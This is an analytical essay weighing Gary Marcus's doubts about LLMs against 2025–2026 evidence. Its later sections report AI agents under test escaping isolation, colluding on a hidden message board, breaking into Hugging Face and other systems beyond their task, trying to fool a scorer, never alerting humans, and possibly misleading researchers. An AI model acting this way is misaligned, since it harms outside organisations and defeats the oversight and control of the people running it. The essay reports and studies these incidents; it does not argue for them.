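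Even the careful version of Marcus's claim was premature. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3 at this sort of everyday reasoning, and as far as outsiders can tell, that was largely because OpenAI trained a bigger network on more text.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. This narrower claim about size has held up better. In late 2024 companies found that making models larger was improving them less than before, and they put more effort into reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Newport found in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that it was slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others, as Marcus had predicted. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist famous for arguing that more computing power eventually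 beats clever design, also came to share Marcus's view of LLMs. According to R&D World, Sutton wrote that Marcus had been "the first to bite the bullet".

But a disappointing launch is a poor measure of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that GPT-5 could handle software tasks about three and a half times as long as those the best model could handle six months earlier. Companies had found other ways to improve their models, so progress continued after pure scaling slowed.

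### His yearly predictions

Marcus makes predictions every New Year and grades them himself a year later. For 2024 he expected seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, no massive advance (GPT-5 would either not appear or disappoint), price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust fix for hallucinations, modest corporate adoption, and modest profits. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money".

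That is generous. Developers released about twenty models of GPT-4's class in 2024, going by Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used in training. Marcus was right that GPT-5 would not appear that year, which many forecasters had expected. But in December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that by the company's own figures solved about 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Marcus put an asterisk next to o3 because OpenAI had not released it. He had some reason for caution, since Epoch later measured the released version at about 10%, but even that was a large advance.

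Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence, and by his own count, 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones came true. Someone who was 95% sure of each would expect about that many, so he seems to know how confident to be. It is harder to tell whether he understands AI better than his opponents do, because many of the predictions were that something would stay the same. "Hallucinations will continue to haunt generative AI" has no threshold, so almost any hallucination would make it true.

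His prediction that AI agents would be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable was riskier, since executives were promising that agents would transform office work that year, but it held up. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Programming was the main exception, and Marcus had allowed for exceptions in narrow uses.

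One of his low-confidence predictions also nearly came true. He thought generative AI might play an important part in a large cyberattack in 2025. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done most of the work. Some passwords that Claude reported obtaining did not work.

His worst predictions have been about money. He admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, and then said that valuations might start to fall in 2025, but they rose steeply that year. He then predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", although he said valuations might rise further before they fell. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) reported that AI shares were at last falling and conceded that high valuations had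 lasted much longer than he expected. By his figures, Nvidia had lost 29% in six months, and Anthropic, which had hoped to go public at $2 trillion, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. But even $1.5 trillion is about eight times the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in September 2025, so 2025 was not the peak.

The bubble may still burst, but a forecast of a fall is too vague to score if it allows for any rise beforehand. A crash would also have little to do with whether the technology works, since many people lost money investing in railways even though railways worked.

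### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Marcus got support from researchers at Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. A simulator checked every move.

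In Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but past a certain size both kinds solved almost none. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although their token limits allowed more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Marcus wrote in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* that the paper had all but demolished the idea that LLMs can reason reliably.

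Critics soon found problems with the study. Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude as his co-author. He later said he had meant it partly as a joke, and it contained mistakes, but it made two serious points. The River Crossing puzzle asks the player to ferry pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted the models as failing it. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out in one answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models wrote one.

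Including impossible puzzles was a plain error, and those results are worthless. The limit on output explains the failures at fifteen disks, but not the ones at ten, where the full list of moves would fit. It also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but failed a River Crossing with three pairs that takes only 11. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common on the internet, while this version of River Crossing is rarer. That fits Marcus's view that LLMs do worse on problems less like their training data.

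The models may have failed at ten disks because of occasional slips. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Most people who know exactly how to solve the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere if they had to write out a thousand moves. So the study is decent evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable on long problems, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason.

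### Unfamiliar games and research mathematics

In his 2022 essay, Marcus described a contest to play NetHack, a 1987 computer game that generates a new dungeon each time someone plays. A program of hand-written rules beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one. Marcus suspected that the neural networks lost because they could not memorise the dungeon, which fitted his older argument about unfamiliar inputs.

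The ARC Prize Foundation runs tests designed to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. At first, the best models scored in the low single digits. In February 2026, Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI score at release was 0.5%. According to the foundation, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its context.

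These results count heavily against the claim that LLMs can't deal with unfamiliar problems. Marcus could reply that companies can make thousands of similar games and train on them, so a game that is new to the public may not be very new to the model. That suspicion is reasonable, but even if it is correct, a model that practises on some games and then learns others has extended what it learned to new cases, which is much of what Marcus said networks did badly.

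Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because between those dates Epoch corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can't account for a rise of that size.

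On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* says the company used 10,000 agents, and that they took the same broad approach as Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and his collaborator Levent Alpöge, who were also using an LLM. OpenAI had started after hearing rumours of a rival effort.

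Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the 166-page proof was technically correct. But in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. His complaint is about the writing and OpenAI's behavior. If the proof is correct, an AI has done something that mathematicians had attempted for decades, even if the proof is hard to understand.

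A month later OpenAI published hundreds more results from the same unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI". He thought OpenAI might instead have cleverly combined artificial training examples with Lean, a program that checks proofs, in a way that would not work outside mathematics. He couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not explained how the system worked or how often it failed.

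His questions are good. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts in the release. The model is very reliable if it attempted 800 problems to produce them and unreliable if it attempted 50,000, though the successful proofs would be just as valuable either way.

His answer also differs greatly from what he was writing in the summer of 2025, when he listed the reasons why predictions of AGI within two or three years didn't "pass the sniff test". The table compares the main reasons with the position in late 2026.

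| What Marcus said of LLMs in summer 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| They struggle with reasoning and planning | Failed for mathematics and programming |
| They struggle with unfamiliar circumstances | Much weaker since ARC-AGI-3 |
| They outdo human scientists only at menial work | Failed for mathematics |
| They hardly act without human help anywhere | Out of date for software |
| They struggle with reality and make things up | Stands, though he gave no rate to compare |
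| They lack stable models of the world | Too vague to score without an agreed test |
| They lose to cheap specialised programs, for example at chess | Matters less, since an LLM can run such a program |
| Nobody has a principled solution to these problems | Too vague to score, since "principled" is a matter of taste |

Some of these were accurate when he wrote them. For instance, he said that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessors, and in OpenAI's own test on questions about people, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. Marcus also predicted only that the problems would not all be solved within 24 to 36 months, a period that ends in the summer of 2028 at the latest. But he had offered the list as a description of what LLMs are like, and several items were out of date barely a year later.

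### Ability and reliability

A system can get better at hard problems and still be a poor choice for a job where mistakes matter. If a task takes $n$ steps, and the system gets each step right with probability $p$ and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of finishing correctly is

$$p^n$$

With 99% success per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 99.9%, it is about 90%. A model that looks almost perfect in a short demonstration can therefore fail most of the time at a long job.

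Engineers can reduce the problem by catching mistakes along the way. Suppose three copies of the model do each step, the majority decides, and the copies' mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two copies get a step wrong is about 0.03%, and the chance of finishing all 100 steps rises from 37% to about 97%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. A small LLM made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, although the researchers had told it the strategy and split the puzzle into single moves. Voting helps less when every copy makes the same mistake, or when a question has no single right answer.

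METR's measurements give some idea of the gap between AI's ability and its reliability. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. It then estimates the AI's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was under four minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours.

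METR also calculates the horizon for 80% success. On its older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that AI agents fail at a roughly constant rate per minute of work, as in the formula above. A constant rate alone would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% one, or roughly an hour and a half. Opus 4.5's was much shorter, so the length of a task explains only part of its failures. The model must sometimes have failed short tasks for other reasons and completed long ones by correcting its own mistakes.

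For many jobs even 80% is far too low. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure isn't a reliable estimate, because it goes well beyond what METR measured, and a couple of hundred tasks are too few to measure 99% success properly. But it shows how much the headline number depends on the choice of 50%.

In May 2026, after METR's figure for Mythos had alarmed people on social media, Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. His main point was that the graph required only 50% success and so "does not address reliable performance". He added that the tasks are about software, that a real engineer may oversee a project for months, and that few things double forever. A baby, for example, doubles its weight in its first few months but doesn't keep doubling it until age eighteen.

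METR's researchers agree with some of this. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the time horizon work wrote that people overstate its precision. He also explained that a four-hour horizon measures how much human work an AI can replace, not how long it can work alone, and that the AI usually finishes much faster. The margin of error is also wide, running from under two hours to more than twenty for Opus 4.5. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models progressed during 2025. METR has since added more long tasks.

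But Marcus's point about the 50% bar is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because the 80% horizon has been rising too. It is about three hours for Mythos, compared with 27 minutes for a model released the previous November, though METR changed its set of tasks in between. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. If that continues, it will take about ten months for models to do at 80% reliability what Mythos does at 50%. Requiring more reliability, at least up to 80%, would then only delay the same milestones. It is still unknown whether the 99% horizon will rise as fast, and that matters more for a bank or a hospital.

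Marcus also noted that Mythos was close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's broader index of AI abilities. But Epoch found that the best score on the index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

He also defends his doubts by arguing that the recent methods work best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This fits the autumn's mathematical results, but it fits the persuasion experiments badly, because AI beat champion debaters even though a computer can't check which argument will change someone's mind.

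In the May post, Marcus did make one forecast that a single published score could settle. He expected Mythos to score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. More forecasts like this would make his doubts easier to test.

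### Whether tool use proves him right

Marcus thinks the progress of 2026 partly confirms his theory. He wrote in May that much of it probably came from conventional software around the LLM, such as programs that run the model's code and check the results. He called this "yet another vindication of neurosymbolic AI".

Marcus has a point. In 2022 he listed arithmetic among the tasks deep learning still struggled with and ordinary software did well. A chatbot that has to multiply two long numbers can now write a line of code and run it, which is the division of labour he recommended. Geoffrey Hinton had told European leaders that putting more money into symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", but companies that give their models code interpreters and proof checkers are following Marcus's view instead.

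However, most of the improvement on some tests came from the model itself. The ARC Prize Foundation treats its standard software as the fair basis for comparing models on ARC-AGI-3, and with that software Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 had six weeks earlier. Added software features raised Astra's score further, to 99.9%, so the surrounding software matters too. But those features manage the model's working memory, which can hardly be called symbolic reasoning.

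In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with a hybrid system that wrote its proofs in Lean so that a computer could check each step. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with LLMs alone. These neural networks wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

Marcus could answer that symbolic software helped to train these models, and it probably was important, since programs that mark answers automatically can generate huge numbers of exercises. But using such software in training doesn't make it part of the finished model. In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis wanted a machine with built-in knowledge of time, space and causality, and there is no sign that OpenAI built anything like that into Astra.

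Marcus was therefore right to expect that neural networks would do better with conventional software than without it, and anyone who wanted to do without symbols entirely was wrong. The progress of 2026 gives little support to his more ambitious idea, that AI needs built-in common sense.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks arguing that AGI already existed. They said that general intelligence can't require perfection, since nobody is good at everything. They also cited the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In a 2025 study, judges took the LLM GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

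Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version in Marcus's newsletter. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argued that the essay confused good test results with intelligence. They noted that simple chatbots had fooled judges in Turing tests years earlier by exploiting people's gullibility. They also compared LLMs to the pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

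Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgment, while the LLMs usually still gave a confident answer. The verdicts alone don't show this difference, which matters a great deal when you have to decide whether to rely on one.

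Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few firms have made money from it. The estimate is a forecast, and the report may only show that companies are slow to reorganise around a new technology. They also object to judging intelligence purely by behaviour, but they cite with approval Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which considers only how well an agent achieves its goals in a wide range of environments, not how it does so.

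They have a good case that AGI should include reliability, since most people who used the term in the past seem to have meant something dependable. By that definition the LLMs of February 2026 fell short, and Astra probably does too. But Marcus can then accept any new achievement and still say that the system isn't reliable enough. To test his view, he and his opponents have to agree beforehand on how reliable is enough, and he has done that once.

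### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins. They agreed that this would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks are:

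- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without making anything up
- answer questions about a new novel reliably, including about what the author leaves unsaid
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
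- write books, both fiction and non-fiction, that could win a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays that could win an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

For books, screenplays and discoveries, the AI must have little or no human help. One program doesn't have to do everything, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. A panel of judges will decide.

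If Brundage loses he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. Brundage therefore breaks even only if his chance of winning is at least

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

Brundage is risking $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even on average. They later added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and don't imply that Marcus lacks it. Both men have also promised to donate the money whoever wins, so the bet decides who picks the charities. If they would have donated it anyway, the break-even figure stays the same, because each man is risking his say over his own stake to gain a say over the other's. But losing will hurt less than losing cash would.

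If the ten tasks were equally likely and independent, Brundage would need about an 89% chance on each to have a 91% chance of getting eight. That was extremely confident at the end of 2024. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

The judges have not ruled on any of it, and Marcus said at the end of 2025 that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". Brundage's chances have surely improved since then. ARC-AGI-3 closely resembles the video game task. Many of the manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 came with proofs in Lean, so translating proofs looks achievable too, though Marcus and Brundage later agreed that an AI must get 20 out of 20 papers right. The Navier–Stokes proof might count as a great discovery, but Marcus could fairly ask how much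 it owed to human ideas, and whether it has shifted any paradigm when mathematicians have so far learned little from it.

Several of the other tasks test reliability directly. A legal brief with one invented case fails, and so does a program with one bug. Marcus wins if AI fails at just three of the ten. If judges decide that it can't write a prize-worthy book or screenplay without much human help, Brundage will need AI to succeed at all eight others, including the Nobel-level discovery and the 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

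## Whether the 2026 agent incidents show unreliable machines or capable ones

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had asked them to. Marcus blames products that don't follow instructions and careless companies that run them. Others think the problem is different, because the agents did something very skilful that their makers didn't want. Both sides can cite the same investigations to support their view.

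### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym. Each agent gets a practice program with a known flaw and passes if it uses that flaw to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, cut off from the wider internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote after six days at OpenAI. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

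OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied into a public dataset. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Over the following week, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. This was a serious intrusion, but far less severe than the catastrophes Marcus warns of.

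The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI had never switched on any check of how they got the flag, so an agent could have submitted it on the first evening and passed. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would check their methods and fail them for cheating. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 had that as their main motive, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. METR used AI to sort the motives and didn't have time to check the results carefully.

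### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. A misconfigured test is first of all a human mistake, so the disclosure supports Marcus's complaint about careless companies more than it supports any theory about the machines.

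On 9 October *The New York Times* reported another incident involving Anthropic's agents. Marcus called it "fairly serious", but he was already campaigning for a pause, and his description doesn't show how much damage the incident did. In early September the journalist Shakeel Hashim had posted about another incident at OpenAI, saying that its agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board.

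These are probably not the only cases. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

### Defective brakes and careless companies

Marcus took the news fairly calmly at first. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he pointed out that OpenAI had run the test with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do, and he thought those safeguards might have prevented the break-in. He also took some comfort that the agents were "just trying to cheat on a test" and had not developed a motive of their own. But he expected more incidents, because every safeguard built so far has turned out to be permeable.

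In September he still believed that good security practice could probably have prevented the attack. Many people in computer security had said so from the start. TechFinitive called it a "Security 101 lesson" in the full title of *Hugging Face attack isn’t an AI wake-up call*, and Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considered it a systems problem more than an alignment problem.

OpenAI's chronology supports them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same kind of activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The company rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed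 testing. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The company now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in.

Careful staff could not have prevented everything, since the agents exploited several previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. But Marcus's case about carelessness is strong, because somebody could have acted on the warnings in May and June without knowing about those flaws.

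In October he extended it from OpenAI to the whole industry, with his comparison to defective brakes. He quoted David Robinson, who had recently left an AI company. Robinson thought that losing control of AI could do far more harm than a meltdown at one nuclear plant, and that the companies' controls were nowhere near what the world expects of such a plant.

The brakes comparison is about the machines, and some of the evidence fits it well. In one episode OpenAI describes, an agent had written in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on, even though the second had no more authority than it did.

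METR had trouble of its own with GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR used copies of Sol to analyse them. One copy missed a large amount of data, and another described differences between two datasets that didn't exist. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. So the model that helped to break into Hugging Face was also an unreliable research assistant, which is much what Marcus would have predicted. (It also makes METR's finer statistics less certain, and METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled it on purpose.)

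### His forecast of a major cyber incident

How bold Marcus's forecast of 4 September was (over 50% for a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI within twelve months) depends on what he means by "major". If such incidents happen independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of at least one in a year is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

This is more than 50% if $\lambda$ is above about 0.69, or one incident every 17 months. The Hugging Face and German website incidents both came to light in the seven weeks before he wrote. If he would count another incident like the one at Hugging Face as major, his forecast was cautious. If he meant something like the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, over 50% was a bold estimate, because OpenAI's agents had done nothing like that.

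"Attributable to OpenAI" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers agents that escape from OpenAI's own laboratory. It is less clear whether it covers a criminal who attacks a hospital using ChatGPT, or using a Chinese model trained on OpenAI's outputs.

October brought a wave of security alerts, and Zvi Mowshowitz described one day as probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity so far. Somebody had leaked news of a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, a day before a fix was ready, and there were several unrelated incidents. That fits Marcus's general expectation that things would get worse, but it doesn't fulfil his forecast, because the flaw was in PHP and Mowshowitz doesn't trace it to OpenAI. To fulfil the forecast, a serious attack would have to be connected to OpenAI's agents or models, which is difficult because attackers don't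 usually reveal what they used.

### Skilled agents with the wrong aim

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the Hugging Face break-in the first cyberattack that an AI had conceived, designed and carried out. She wrote that people in the industry had long expected something like it, and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it. Casey Newton, who had argued with Marcus about scepticism in 2024, took a similar view in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, complaining that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

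Much in METR's findings supports this reading. The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and several coordinated the attack itself. They developed rules for pausing or vetoing a plan, and eventually a way to sign messages to prevent impersonation. Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own task, because the result might help the rest. METR thinks the group achieved some things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time.

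The agents also did not simply misunderstand their instructions, which limited them to the intended flaw. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and agents often wrote that it was not. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to do so.

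The comparison with brakes doesn't hold here, because a car with bad brakes fails to stop but doesn't look for a way around the barrier.

The misbehaviour was also more uniform than careless errors would normally be. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Marcus could fairly reply that nearly all of them were copies of one model, so one fault would show up in all of them at once. But that fault would be a consistent tendency to pursue a goal past the limits people had set, and it would be strange to call such consistent behaviour unreliable.

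The evidence also complicates Marcus's reassurance that the system was following instructions and had not built a goal for itself. He is roughly right about how the behaviour started, since every agent began with a task OpenAI had assigned. But OpenAI found that some agents later stopped reasoning about their own task and began collecting passwords and access for the group, a goal they had picked up from other agents. Marcus is right that this isn't a plan to take over the world, but it is more serious than cheating on a test.

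Several writers have warned against making the agents sound human. Shostack's *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* lists anthropomorphism among the main problems, and Haldar preferred the tone of a crash report. They are right that a line of generated reasoning doesn't prove the agent had a feeling or a motive in the human sense. But the agents could be capable without either. They would only need to be good at selecting the steps most likely to lead to a result, including steps that people have forbidden.

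### Would better models offend less?

If unreliability caused the incidents, agents should misbehave less as they improve, just as newer chatbots make fewer mistakes about kitchens and wallets. But agents that competently pursue the wrong goal may misbehave more as they improve, because a better agent can find more ways around an obstacle.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in September. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. In a complete simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

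So the better model offended more than four times as often. But the figures are for completed attacks, and an agent completes an attack only if it tries to and then succeeds:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds, if it tries})$$

The completion rates could reflect a difference in skill, in inclination to misbehave, or both. If both models tried in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, so Astra would be more skilful but no more inclined to misbehave. If both models succeeded whenever they tried, Astra would be between four and five times as inclined to misbehave as Sol. The test also compared only two models, in a simulation, without safeguards that the public version of Astra has, so it can't establish a general trend or show how often customers will see such behaviour.

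It hardly matters to someone whose computers an agent has broken into whether the newer model tried more often or just failed less. Even if the models' inclination to break rules stayed the same, which is the interpretation kindest to Marcus, the harm grew because the models became more capable. A much weaker agent with the same disregard for its instructions would not have got into Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's remark that the trouble with present machines is that they are too unreliable, not too smart.

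OpenAI also has some evidence about models' inclination to misbehave. It says its models have found more complex ways of cheating as they have become more capable. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, the rates of out-of-bounds probing and unauthorised communication rose. The agents that caused the most trouble had also used an enormous amount of reasoning effort. This evidence counts against the idea that misbehaviour fades as models improve.

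But it doesn't show that ability itself causes misbehaviour. Training sometimes rewarded the cheating, as OpenAI admits, so the model may have learned to cheat the way it learned everything else. The test also encouraged cheating, because an agent with an impossible task, a huge budget and no reward for giving up has little else left to try. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

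OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions. A model's inclination to misbehave can evidently change a great deal while its ability stays the same. This supports Marcus's point that the test made things look worse than normal use would. But even a rare fault causes many incidents once a company runs millions of agents.

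A better test would use several generations of models and a forbidden shortcut easy enough for all of them, so that differences in skill wouldn't matter. It would count attempts as well as successes. Some of the tasks would be impossible, and the agent would sometimes have an approved way to stop and say so. Marcus's comparison with a faulty product would gain support if newer models tried the shortcut less often, and the rival reading would if they tried it as often or more, especially on the impossible tasks. Researchers would also need to know how training had shaped each model's behavior, which was outside the scope OpenAI agreed with METR. Shortly before agreeing to that scope, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including what drove the agents and how training produced it.

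Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours the rival reading on what the machines did, and Marcus on how far anyone can depend on them. The agents were very good at hacking and poor at staying within limits. Marcus can call their failure to stay within limits unreliability, and he never promised that better LLMs would cure it. He also correctly expected more incidents, but he can't use them as evidence that the machines are mediocre.

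### What each reading would have people do

The recall Marcus wants treats agents as faulty products and would protect people from those already released. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because most of the agents in that attack ran on a model that was never on the market, and they did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. If the danger comes from capable systems with the wrong aims, the rules have to apply inside the laboratory, before anyone decides whether to sell the systems. The pause on OpenAI that Marcus has called for would do that, so his more drastic proposal is a better fit for the view that the agents were capable than for his own view that they were unreliable.

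OpenAI has taken measures of both kinds. It has isolated its test systems better and now requires monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If one of the most severe alerts goes off, the staff on duty are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for reporting that a task is impossible and to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents. Better isolation would make sense for any faulty machine, but the new training makes sense only if the model had learned the wrong goals, or at least had learned to act as though it had them.

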